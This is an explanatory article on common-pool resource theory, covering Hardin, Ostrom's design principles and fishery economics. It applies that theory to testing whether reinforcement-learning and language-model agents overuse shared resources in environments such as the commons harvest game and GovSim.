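# Do more capable learning agents overuse shared resources, and which rules restrain them?

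## What a shared resource is, and how artificial agents learn to use one

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep others from using, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the rest. Fishing grounds, pastures, forests and groundwater are the usual examples. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) also includes bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers. Artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions to pursue a goal, can also share such resources, for example a simulated lake in a laboratory test or processing time on a real machine. Each agent gains by taking more, but all of them share the loss when the resource runs down.

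Both properties matter. A weather forecast has only the first, because it is hard to keep people from hearing it but one listener does not use it up for the next. A loaf of bread has only the second. When it is hard to keep people out, users are tempted to free-ride, that is, to benefit from others' restraint or contributions without restraining themselves or contributing. A farmer who never helps to clear the irrigation canal still gets water from it. And when whatever one user takes is lost to the others, the resource can run out. The worst case is open access, in which anyone may take without limit.

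In a fishery, the stock is the amount of fish in the water at a given time, and the flow is the catch it can supply. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish add a tenth to their total weight each year. Boats can then land 10 tonnes a year indefinitely. Those 10 tonnes are the sustainable yield, the most that users can take in a period without lowering the next period's stock. If the boats land 30 tonnes instead, 80 tonnes remain at the end of the year, and those add only 8 tonnes the next year. This is overuse, which means taking more than the stock can replace, so that less is available later. If the boats keep landing 30 tonnes a year, the fish run out in the fifth year. Real fish do not grow at a constant rate, but their regrowth also depends on the size of the stock.

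### Hardin's argument and Ostrom's reply

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) makes the best-known argument that users will ruin such a resource. Its example is a pasture open to all. A herder who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds, which Hardin puts at nearly +1. The animal also causes overgrazing, but all the herders share that loss, so its owner bears only a fraction of −1. Every herder therefore keeps adding animals.

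If adding an animal gains its owner *g* and does total damage *D*, shared equally among *N* herders, the owner benefits whenever *g* is greater than *D*/*N*, while the group as a whole loses whenever *D* is greater than *g*. With ten herders and a gain of 1, any animal that does more than 1 but less than 10 units of damage benefits its owner but harms the group. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each participant gains by acting selfishly, although all would be better off if none did.

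Hardin thought a shared pasture could last for centuries while war, poaching and disease kept people and cattle few, and that ruin began when their numbers reached the limit of what the land could support. He proposed private property for resources that can be fenced. For those that can't, he proposed laws and taxes, which he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

Ostrom studied places where people had long shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals. Residents of the Swiss village of Törbel founded an association in 1483 to regulate their alpine pasture, forests and waste land. A regulation of 1517 forbade any citizen to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. This is an early example of a boundary rule, which sets who may take from the resource, where, and how much. The official who enforced it kept half of the fines. Cheating was hard to hide,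 because each family's share of the summer cheese depended on a count of its cows. The land stayed productive for centuries. In Japan, where thousands of villages once held about 12 million hectares in common, the researcher Margaret McKean had found no commons that suffered ecological destruction while it was still a commons.

Unlike the herders in the story, these villagers had an institution, which is a set of rules about use together with whatever makes the users follow them. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*, argue that the story confuses open access with a commons, which can have members and rules, and that it assumes the herders cannot talk to one another. Hardin, who wrote the story, had already conceded part of this in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), where he said his most serious mistake had been to leave out the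 word "unmanaged".

The two positions are therefore closer than people usually think, since one describes what happens without rules and the other describes rules that some users managed to make and keep. This leaves open how often users succeed. Ostrom chose the Swiss and Japanese cases because they had lasted, and contrasted them with cases where users had not solved the problem, including fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka.

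### The eight principles, and how well cases support them

The particular rules differed from place to place, so Ostrom looked for features that the lasting institutions had in common. She found seven, plus an eighth for resources that belong to larger systems, and called them design principles:

1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows who may take from the resource and where it ends.
2. Fit: limits on taking suit local conditions and match the labour, materials or money that users put in.
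3. Collective choice: most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring: those who watch the resource and its users answer to the users, or are users themselves.
5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious violations.
6. Conflict resolution: users and officials have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
7. The right to organise: outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
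8. Nested enterprises: organisations at several levels share the work of governing a large system.

She called the list "still quite speculative" and did not claim that every principle was necessary. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) compared the list with research from the following twenty years. They collected 91 studies and coded 77 cases of communities that managed a resource, recording whether management had succeeded over the long term and whether each principle was present. They also split three of the principles in two. Many case descriptions lacked information on some principles, so the totals differ from row to row.

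| Condition | Successful cases that met it | Failed cases that met it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2. Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Users can change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| 4. Monitors present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
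| 4. Monitors accountable to the users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Cheap conflict resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. Right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Nested enterprises | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every condition was more common among the successes than among the failures. But a condition is informative only if the failures tend to lack it, and this varied between conditions. Accountable monitors have the strongest support, although it rests on only nine failed cases. Nested enterprises have the weakest support, because most of the failures had them too and theirs was the only association that missed the usual 5% threshold of statistical significance.

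These are correlations, and cause and effect can be reversed. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 forest communities in India in which forests with guards tended to be in worse condition, probably because villagers hire guards when their forest is already in trouble. Other critics say the list leaves out trust, the influence of outside markets and the users' dependence on one another. Cox and colleagues accept that the list is incomplete, and recommend reading the principles as probabilistic, meaning that a community that follows them is more likely to keep its resource but not certain to.

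Some researchers want to apply the principles to artificial agents. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025), for example, builds them into a theoretical framework for firms that deploy such agents. The principles may not transfer, because the villagers in the lasting cases expected their children to inherit the land and had to live beside anyone they cheated. An artificial agent has nothing similar at stake unless its designers give it a lasting identity and some record of past dealings. Experiments with artificial agents can, however, avoid the problem of the forest guards, since a researcher can run the same agents on the same resource with and without a rule.

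### Agents that learn by reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. At each step it receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, which is just a number, say 1 for each fish caught. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability, given the observation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

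*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + *γ*³*r*₃ + …

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and *γ* is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 saying how much the agent values reward one step later relative to reward now. With *γ* at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. With *γ* at 0.9 it counts for practically nothing.

This matters a great deal for a resource that regrows. In the lake described above, a tonne of fish left in the water becomes 1.1 tonnes next year. If each step is a year, even a sole owner gains by waiting only if the discount factor *γ* is above roughly 0.91, so that 1.1 × *γ* is greater than 1. Ostrom similarly argued that local fishers who hope their grandchildren will fish the same waters care more about future catches than trawler crews who can move along the coast.

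In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained agents with Q-learning, a widely used method. Each agent keeps an estimate of the total future reward from each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally acts at random in case something else works better. After each action, it corrects that action's estimate using the reward it received and the highest estimate in its new situation. A neural network stores the estimates because there are too many situations to list.

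The agents played the commons harvest game, a grid world in which apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby, and never regrow if none remain. They were independent learners, meaning that each learned from its own reward and treated the others as part of the environment. Restraint is hard for such an agent to learn when others are present, because if it leaves an apple and a neighbour takes it, the agent gets no reward for having held back.

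An agent alone on a small map learned a nearly optimal way to harvest apples while keeping them growing. Groups on a larger map did much worse. For about 900 episodes (runs of the game from a fresh start), the agents were still clumsy and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at harvesting and stripped the map. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they moved at random. The harvest recovered later, while the agents were learning to hit one another with a beam that removes its target from the game for 25 steps. With fewer agents harvesting at once, the apples could regrow.

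Three different problems are easy to confuse in this experiment. Agents may fail to learn how the resource regrows, though the solo run makes that explanation less likely, even if its smaller map means the comparison is not exact. Agents that could manage the resource alone may still deplete it together. They may also fight over it, which in this game coincided with a healthier stock. The total harvest alone would show the recovery but not the fighting.

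### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent makes its decisions using a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text. The model reads a description of the agent's situation and writes what the agent will do. For example, it might read how many tons of fish are in a lake and how many others fish there, then write how many tons the agent will catch this month.

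Such an agent starts the test with knowledge and dispositions from its training. Its training text very probably included discussions of overfishing and of the tragedy of the commons by name, and its developers have usually trained it further to follow instructions and behave in certain ways. During the test, it usually does not learn from rewards. Its network stays fixed, and its behaviour changes only as its input text changes, for instance when a record of past catches or conversations grows longer.

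Agents can show the same restraint for different reasons. A reinforcement learner develops restraint from the rewards in the test, and an experimenter can watch this happen over thousands of episodes. A language-model agent may hold back in the first month, perhaps because it has worked out how fast the fish stock regrows, or because it is repeating a familiar lesson about overfishing. One way to find out which is to keep the numbers the same and change the scenario.

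### What "more capable" can mean

The word "capable" also has several meanings. It can mean harvesting skill, which is how quickly and accurately an agent finds and takes units of the resource, or network size, which is the number of adjustable values in the agent's neural network. It can mean foresight, the ability to take later consequences into account, or reasoning, such as working through the arithmetic of regrowth. It can also mean modelling other agents, which is predicting what they will do and how they will react.

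These capabilities need not all affect resource use in the same way. An agent that is better at harvesting empties a lake faster. Foresight gives a sole owner a reason to hold back, but in a group it might equally lead an agent to expect that the others will take whatever it leaves. A finding that "more capable" agents overuse a resource is of little use unless we know which capability the experimenters varied.

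Anyone who plans to put several agents on one resource needs to know whether the group will overuse it and which rules will prevent that. The first step is to calculate the sustainable yield and how much selfish agents would take, because without those figures nobody can tell overuse from heavy but safe use. The second is to choose a test environment and what to measure in it. The third is to vary the agents' capability, one kind at a time, and then the scarcity of the resource and the number of agents. If the agents overuse the resource, the next step is to test the rules that work in human commons, starting with limits on who may take and how much, then adding monitoring, penalties and rules that the agents make for themselves. The last step is to change the agents and check whether the rules still hold.

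## Calculating how much use a resource can bear and what selfish agents will take

Before running any agents, a tester can calculate the sustainable yield and how much competent but selfish agents would take. If agents take less than the selfish amount, something is restraining them, such as a rule or a disposition from their training. If they take more, they are probably making a mistake, because self-interest alone does not explain the excess.

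### A lake that doubles every month

Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Five agents fish in it once a month, and the fish they leave double by the next month, up to the 100-ton limit. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses these rules in GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents harvest a shared resource monthly and talk between harvests.

If the agents take 50 tons from the full lake, the remaining 50 double and fill it again. The sustainable yield is 50 tons a month, or 10 tons for each agent. Taking less gains nothing, since the lake has no room for more fish. At that rate, the group catches 600 tons a year, or 120 each. *Kant-Q* (2026) recreates this lake model for reinforcement learners, and its agents reach 120 tons each when the algorithm learns one action for all of them.

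Suppose each agent takes 12 tons instead of 10. In the first month they take 60 and leave 40, which double to 80. In the second month they take 60 and leave 20, which double to 40. In the third month they try to take 60 but get only the remaining 40, which empties the lake. They have caught 160 tons, about a quarter of what they would have caught in a year at 10 tons each.

They could have repaired the damage, but the loss grows quickly with each month of overuse. After one month, the group can refill the lake by taking only 30 tons in the second, for a total catch of 90 tons over two months instead of 100. After two months, it has to take nothing in the third and 30 tons in the fourth, for a total of 150 tons over four months instead of 200.

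A selfish agent will leave a ton of fish in the water only if its share of what that ton becomes is worth more to it than taking the ton now. When fewer than 50 tons remain after the harvest, one more ton left in the water becomes two. A lone user gets both tons the next month, so leaving the ton is worthwhile if the user's discount factor, *γ*, is above 1/2. If five users split the next month's fish equally, each gets only 0.4 tons back, so leaving the ton isn't worthwhile however patient the user is. In general, if each unit left becomes *g* units and *n* users share them equally, leaving a unit is worthwhile only when *γg*/*n* is greater than 1.

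If all five agents in the lake follow the same reasoning, each asks for as much as it can get, and they empty the lake in the first month with 20 tons each. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. An agent that asked for less would just leave more for the other four. Selfish agents therefore take 100 tons in total, against 600 with restraint. The same agent can conserve the lake when it is alone and deplete it when others share it, with no change in its skill or patience. The apple-harvesting agents that Perolat and colleagues trained showed this pattern.

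### When harvesting has a cost

Selfish agents empty this lake partly because catching a fish costs them nothing. Real fishing takes labour and fuel, and more of both when fish are scarce. In 1951, the economist H. Scott Gordon saw that the number of lobster traps and fishermen on Canada's Prince Edward Island had grown substantially, but the catch had not risen in years and the fishermen were poor (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024, *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*). In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), Gordon traced such problems to the lack of economic rent, meaning a surplus over the cost of fishing, from fishing grounds open to everyone.

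The model that grew out of this work has two equations:

growth of the stock per period = *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*)

catch per period = *qES*

Here *S* is the stock, *K* is the largest stock the environment can support, and *r* is the growth rate per fish when fish are few. *E* is the total fishing effort, such as the number of days boats spend at sea, and *q* is harvesting skill, the fraction of the stock that one unit of effort catches. The stock's total growth is slow when there are few fish to breed and when the stock is close to *K*. Growth peaks at *rK*/4, when the stock is half of *K*, and this is the largest catch the fishery can sustain.

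One unit of effort catches *qS* fish. If each fish sells for *p*, that unit earns *pqS*, and it costs *c*. Under open access, people add effort as long as *pqS* is greater than *c*. Their fishing lowers the stock, and they stop adding effort when earnings just cover costs, at *pqS* = *c*. The stock therefore settles at

*S** = *c*/(*pq*)

and nobody makes a profit. A sole owner would stop much earlier. The owner's profit is zero at a stock of *K*, where there is no catch, and zero again at *S**, where there is no margin. It peaks halfway between the two. The table compares the two outcomes for *K* = 100, *r* = 1, *p* = 1 and *c* = 2.

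| Skill *q* | Stock, open access | Catch, open access | Stock, sole owner | Catch, sole owner | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 0.08 | 25 | 18.75 | 62.5 | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| 0.16 | 12.5 | 10.9 | 56.25 | 24.6 | 19.1 |

At a skill of 0.02, fishing does not pay even when the fish stock is full. Doubling the skill to 0.04 raises the open-access catch to its peak of 25. Each further doubling halves the stock and lowers the catch, because too few fish are left to breed. An owner who controls the total effort gains from every improvement in skill, because catching the fish takes less effort.

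The harm depends on how the resource regrows. Parent and colleagues show that the biologist Milner Schaefer added the growth equation above in 1957, although economists often credit Gordon with combining biology and economics. Gordon's own version used a simpler equation, in which each increase in effort adds to the catch, but by less than the one before. Under that equation, greater skill would still leave everyone without a profit, but it would never reduce the total catch. A tester therefore has to know how the resource regrows before predicting that better harvesters will get less.

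Open access also assumes that newcomers keep arriving, whereas most tests have a fixed number of agents. If *n* selfish agents each settle on a constant level of effort, the stock ends up at (*K* + *nS**)/(*n* + 1). With a skill of 0.08, five agents would hold the stock at 37.5, between the owner's 62.5 and the open-access level of 25. Measuring only the catch would not distinguish the five agents from the owner, because the total would be 23.4 in both cases, but the five would use two-thirds more effort and make little more than half the profit.

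In this model, only the cost of harvesting, *c*, stops open access from emptying the resource. When *c* is zero, the open-access stock is zero too. Many artificial environments set this cost at or near zero, which removes or weakens the restraint.

### When agents look ahead

The agents in this model respond only to today's profit. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, analysed players who look ahead. Their example was countries in dispute over fishing rights, each of which accounts for the other's effect on the stock.

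The model measures the stock as a fraction of its natural maximum, so a full stock is 1. If the players leave an amount *y*, the next period starts with *yᵃ*, where the growth exponent *a* is between 0 and 1. For example, if *a* is 0.5, leaving 0.25 gives 0.5. Each player values a catch by its logarithm, so each extra fish adds less value than the one before. The discount factor *b* plays the same role as *γ* above.

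Levhari and Mirman solved the game for two players, and *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) gives the solution for any number *n*. It takes three steps:

1. Suppose that each player always takes the same share *w* of the stock *x*. One per cent more fish today then means one per cent more catch today, *a* per cent more stock next period, *a*² per cent the period after, and so on. With discounting, the value of the stock to a player is *A* log *x* plus a constant, where *A* = 1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + … = 1/(1 − *ab*).
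2. A player who takes *h* while the others take their shares leaves *x* − *h* − (*n* − 1)*wx*. The player chooses *h* to maximise log *h* + *abA* log(*x* − *h* − (*n* − 1)*wx*). At the best choice, one more fish is worth as much in the catch as in the water, so 1/*h* equals *abA* divided by the amount left.
3. All players are alike, so *h* = *wx* and the amount left is (1 − *nw*)*x*. Substituting these gives 1 − *nw* = *abAw*, and therefore

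*w* = (1 − *ab*)/(*n* − (*n* − 1)*ab*)

With *a* at 0.5, the players together take the following share of the stock each period:

| Discount factor *b* | One player | Two players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75.0% | 85.7% | 93.8% |
| 0.9 | 55.0% | 71.0% | 85.9% |
| 0.99 | 50.5% | 67.1% | 83.6% |

A group of any size that maximised its members' joint benefit would take the shares shown for one player. Throughout the table, the share taken falls with patience and rises with the number of players. The number of players matters more in this example, since five very patient players take a larger share than one impatient player. With *b* at 0.9, a lone player ends up with a stock of 0.45 and a catch of about 0.25 per period, while five players end up with a stock of 0.14 and a combined catch of 0.12. *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (2025)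 points out that, in the limit of a very large group, no individual can save the resource by changing only its own behaviour.

The logarithm makes a catch of zero infinitely bad, so these players never take everything, and small stocks regrow very fast. The model therefore predicts a poor fishery but never an empty one. *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) also considers a resource that grows at a constant rate, which can disappear. With growth of 15% per period and a discount factor of 0.9, two players who coordinate leave 90% of the stock each period, and it grows by 3.5%. Two selfish players leave about 82%, and the stock shrinks by about 6% each period until almost nothing remains.

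Few real resources have such neat formulas, but a tester can still compute the benchmarks numerically. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) computes them for an energy reserve shared by four users. In the scarcest condition, the users needed 11 kWh from the reserve per round, but the reserve could replace at most 9.17. They could make up the difference by switching off some appliances or contributing surplus energy. With a discount factor of 0.95, the computed selfish users kept the reserve at or above the level where it grows fastest. At 0.90, they let it fall, on average, 58% below that level. The calculation is approximate and considers only users who contribute, save and withdraw in fixed proportions. Even so, it shows that selfish agents don't always deplete what they share, and that a small change in patience can decide the outcome.

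### When patience can enforce restraint

Levhari and Mirman's players decide how much to take based only on the current stock. Agents that remember what others did can each take a fair share and threaten to take all they can once anyone takes more. The theory of repeated games covers when this threat is enough to hold everyone to a fair share.

An agent with discount factor *γ* that takes 10 tons a month from the lake forever values that catch at 10/(1 − *γ*) tons today. Its best way to cheat is to take all 60 tons that the other four leave, which empties the lake. If it took less, the others could take the remaining fish the following month. The agent therefore does at least as well by holding back if 10/(1 − *γ*) is at least 60, which requires *γ* to be at least 5/6. For example, it holds back at 0.9, where the future catch is worth 100 tons, but cheats at 0.8, where it is worth 50. With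 *n* users sharing the same lake, the threshold is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 1/2 for a lone user and about 0.91 for ten.

Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, worked out what such threats can achieve in the fish war, where cheating makes the players return to selfish fishing instead of leaving the lake empty. With *a* at 0.5, the threat can keep two players on the best joint plan if *b* is at least about 0.55. With five players, *b* must be at least about 0.60. These thresholds are lower than those for the lake, partly because the logarithm makes a single very large catch less tempting.

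Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, asked how many participants a threat can hold together. Suppose that restraint earns the whole group *G* more per period than selfish fishing does, and that a cheat can make a one-off profit of *T* by fishing the stock down. The cheat keeps all of *T* but bears only 1/*N* of the later loss, where *N* is the number of participants. Restraint therefore pays only if

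*N* < *γG*/((1 − *γ*)*T*)

For a stock that grows by at most 20% per period and is cheap to fish, this allows only 2 participants at a discount factor of 0.9, 3 at 0.95 and 15 at 0.99. The punishment only has to last long enough to outweigh the gain from cheating.

Hannesson's model also suggests that harvesting skill can undermine such agreements. When he raised the minimum cost of catching fish from a tenth of their price to nine-tenths, the number of participants that a threat could keep in an agreement roughly doubled. Greater skill has the opposite effect because it lowers costs, which lets a cheat profitably fish the stock down much further. Unequal skill can reduce the number even more, to little more than two, if one participant has somewhat lower costs than the rest and can go on fishing profitably after the others have to stop. This is a reason to repeat a test after upgrading only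 one agent in a group.

The argument also holds only if agents notice cheating, and Hannesson assumes they do so after one period. It fails if the agents know when the game will end. In the last month nobody gains by leaving fish, so everyone takes what they can. Because this will happen anyway, threatening it can't deter cheating the month before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, so selfish agents that follow it empty the lake at the start. To test whether threats work, a designer has to hide from the agents which month is last or make the end uncertain.

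Even when all these conditions hold, patience makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. "Everyone grabs" is still a Nash equilibrium of the lake at any discount factor, and the theory does not predict which of the two outcomes a group of learning agents will reach. Finding out requires experiments that vary the agents' patience.

### Why "capability" has no single effect

Amir and Nannerup found that agents with better information do not always manage a resource better. They compared selfish players in the fish war who had different amounts of information. Players who had to fix all their future catches at the start reached the best joint outcome. Players who saw the stock each period and adjusted their catches to it did worst. Players who could also remember past catches, and so make threats, did better than the second group, and could match the best outcome for some values of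 the growth and discount factors.

Suppose the other four agents at the lake will take exactly 10 tons each, whatever happens. An agent that takes one ton too many must then take two tons fewer the next month to refill the lake, so it bears the whole loss from its own overuse. But if the others take less when they see a lower stock, they bear part of that loss. They also take more when the stock is higher, so part of what an agent leaves in the lake goes to them.

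Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could use this result by making users submit binding plans in advance. The result holds only if users affect one another through the stock alone. If they also compete on price, for example, fixed plans no longer guarantee the best outcome. Fixed plans also can't respond to random changes in the stock.

In theory, therefore, greater capability can either increase or reduce overuse of a shared resource. An agent that is better at arithmetic can work out that 12 tons each is more than the lake can replace, which is a reason to take less. But it can also work out that a ton it leaves for next month will bring it only 0.4 tons in return, which is a reason to take more.

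## Choosing a test environment and measuring overuse

To compare agents with these benchmarks, a tester needs an environment with a stock that the agents can destroy, a separate reward for each agent, and a known sustainable yield. If the stock refills every round however much the agents take, overuse does them no harm. If every agent receives the group's total, no agent can gain while the others lose. And if the sustainable yield is unknown, the tester can't tell a heavy harvest from a destructive one.

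Many later tests build on the commons harvest game, which is for agents that learn from rewards, or GovSim, which is for agents built on language models. Both environments meet these conditions.

### The commons harvest game

In Perolat and colleagues' game, twelve agents move around a walled grid and get a reward for each apple they reach. An agent sees only 20 squares ahead and 10 to each side. At each step it can move one square, turn, stand still or fire a beam. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and then the map resets.

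A picked apple regrows with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. The table also gives the slower regrowth rates from *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a later collection of test environments.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step, original game | Chance of regrowth per step, Melting Pot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
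| 2 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.025 |

A tester can work out the sustainable yield of a small patch, though no simple formula gives it for a whole map. Suppose five apple squares form a plus sign, so that each is within two squares of all the others. With three apples left, each of the two empty squares regrows with a probability of 0.05, so the patch produces 0.1 apples per step on average. With four left, it produces 0.05 because only one square is empty. With two left, it produces 0.03 because three squares regrow at 0.01 each. An agent that always leaves three apples can therefore pick about 100 in an episode, while one that strips the patch gets five. At the Melting Pot rates, the careful agent would get only about 50, so harvests from the two versions are not directly comparable.

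A hit from the beam removes the target for 25 steps. It doesn't directly change any agent's reward, but the target can't pick apples while it is away, and the agent that fires loses time aiming. Perolat and colleagues adapted the game from experiments in which people could pay a fee to fine one another.

### GovSim

The lake in the previous section is one of three GovSim scenarios. In the second, shepherds decide how many flocks to send to a pasture with 100 hectares of grass. In the third, factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1% of a river. Piatti and colleagues gave all three the same arithmetic, so if agents manage the lake but ruin the river, the difference comes from how the scenario is described.

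Each run has five agents and lasts up to 12 months. A month goes as follows:

1. Each agent privately decides how much to take.
2. The program carries out all the decisions at once. If the agents ask for more than there is, it hands out the units at random until none are left.
3. A moderator announces how much each agent took, and the agents discuss it in a group chat.
4. What remains doubles, up to 100 units. If the stock falls below 5 units, it collapses and nobody can take any more.

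The instructions explain these rules, give an example of regrowth and tell each agent to maximise its income in the long run. They mention "many months" without specifying the last one, so agents can't easily plan to take as much as possible just before the end. A tester can also switch off the announcement or the discussion to see what effect each has.

### Later suites

Agents that train together may adapt to one another's habits and fail with anyone else. *Melting Pot* tests for this by adding unfamiliar partners. In the first version, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), agents could practise in the physical environment but not with their test partners, and they could not keep learning during the test. The second version has more than 50 environments and 250 such tests. Its three maps for the commons harvest game are an open one, one with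 rooms that a single agent can guard, and one with rooms that take two agents to guard. In one test on the open map, five agents meet two strangers who never fire the beam but harvest unsustainably.

Training in Melting Pot takes a lot of computing. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nine environments of this kind, including the three harvest maps, to run on graphics processors. A single copy of the open map is slower than the original, at about 1,200 steps per second against 3,700, but 4,096 copies running in parallel reach a combined 790,000. This makes it practical to repeat a test many times.

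*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) hides some of the rules from the agents. Apples come in five colours and three stages of ripeness, and the agents must discover what reward each kind gives and how its ripeness affects regrowth. Language-model agents play five rounds of up to 400 steps under the same hidden rules and keep notes between rounds. The program records which rewards each agent has discovered, so a tester can check whether agents that strip the orchard have also discovered fewer of them.

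For very large groups, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a game with two choices. With *n* agents, each takes 1/(2*n*) of the stock if it holds back and 1/*n* if it doesn't. The remaining stock *S′* then grows by 2*S′*(1 − *S′*/*k*), up to a maximum stock of *k*. If a fraction *c* of the agents hold back in every round, the stock settles at *k*(3 − 2/*c*)/*c*. With 80% holding back, it settles at 62.5% of the maximum. If two-thirds or fewer hold back, the stock declines to zero.

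The choice of environment depends on the question:

| Question | Environment | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Do harvesting skill, movement or fighting affect the stock? | Commons harvest game, or its SocialJax version for many runs | The tester must estimate the sustainable yield of each map |
| Do reasoning, discussion or agreed rules affect it? | GovSim | Agents only name an amount, so harvesting skill plays no part |
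| Does restraint last among strangers? | Melting Pot | The main score is average reward, which ignores the stock |
| Do agents misunderstand the resource? | OpenSocialJax | Agents cannot talk to one another |
| Do hundreds of agents behave differently from five? | Two-choice game | Agents cannot choose intermediate amounts |

### Measuring what happened

Perolat and colleagues defined four measures for the commons harvest game, and recent work such as *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) still uses them. For *N* agents over *T* steps, where *Rᵢ* is agent *i*'s total reward:

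- Efficiency is the group's reward per step, *U* = Σ*Rᵢ*/*T*.
- Equality is *E* = 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*|/(2*N*Σ*Rᵢ*). It equals 1 if all agents get the same and 1/*N* if one agent gets everything.
- Sustainability is *S* = Σ*tᵢ*/*N*, where *tᵢ* is the average step at which agent *i* collects a reward. A low value means that most of the harvest came early.
- Peace is *P* = (*NT* − *B*)/*T*, where *B* is the total number of steps that agents spend out of the game after a hit. It equals the average number of agents in play.

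GovSim keeps the equality measure and replaces some of the others. Survival time is the number of months that begin with more than 5 units in stock, and survival rate is the share of runs with a survival time of 12 months. GovSim redefines efficiency as the total catch divided by the largest sustainable catch, which is 600 tons for the lake.

Suppose four groups of five agents each catch 300 tons from the lake in a year, so that all have an efficiency of 50%:

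| Group | Equality | Survival time | Average month of catch | Stock after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: 5 tons each every month | 1 | 12 | 6.5 | 100 |
| Early overuse: 16 tons each in month 1, then 4 each | 1 | 12 | 5.4 | 40 |
| Collapse: 10 tons each for four months, then 20 each | 1 | 5 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Monopoly: one agent takes 25 tons a month, the others none | 0.2 | 12 | 6.5 | 100 |

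The total catch cannot distinguish a group that takes too little from one that destroys the lake. Survival time identifies the collapse but misses the early overuse, which costs the group more than half of its stock. Counting acts of overuse would not reveal much either, because after the first month that group takes exactly what the lake replaces. GovSim's "over-usage" measure, the percentage of individual catches above the sustainable limit, would be only 8%, since 5 of the 60 catches exceed it. (The published formula compares one agent's catch with a limit defined for the whole group, so a tester should first divide the limit by the number of agents.)

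The measures should therefore include the stock itself. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how far and for how long their energy reserve stayed below the level at which it grows fastest. The same measure would detect the early overuse, because that group leaves only 20 tons each month and the lake grows most when 50 remain. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues counted the apples left on the map, but agents that pick nothing also score well on this measure. In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues recorded the step at which agents ate the last apple.

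In the commons harvest game, the sustainability metric is hard to interpret without the peace metric, *P*. If twelve agents score 120 hits in an episode, they lose a total of 3,000 steps, and *P* falls from 12 to 9. This reduces harvesting as much as if three agents had been absent throughout. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes the late recovery in this game to hits removing agents from play rather than to voluntary restraint.

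### Reading a Schelling diagram

These measures describe an outcome but don't show whether any agent had a reason to act differently. To find that out, researchers use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It plots an agent's reward for each of two choices against the number of other agents that make the first choice.

For the lake, let "hold back" mean asking for 10 tons every month for 12 months, and "grab" mean asking for the whole lake. A single grabber empties the lake in the first month. The two rows of payoffs, in tons, are the two lines of the diagram:

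| Others who hold back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for holding back | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 120 |
| Payoff for grabbing | 20 | 22.5 | 26.7 | 35 | 60 |

At each point in the diagram, the higher line shows which choice gives an agent more reward. If one line is higher everywhere, a selfish agent makes that choice whatever the others do. Here the lines cross. Grabbing gives more reward unless all four others hold back, in which case holding back gives twice as much as grabbing. "Everyone grabs" and "everyone holds back" are therefore both equilibria, and the ends of the lines show the reward in each.

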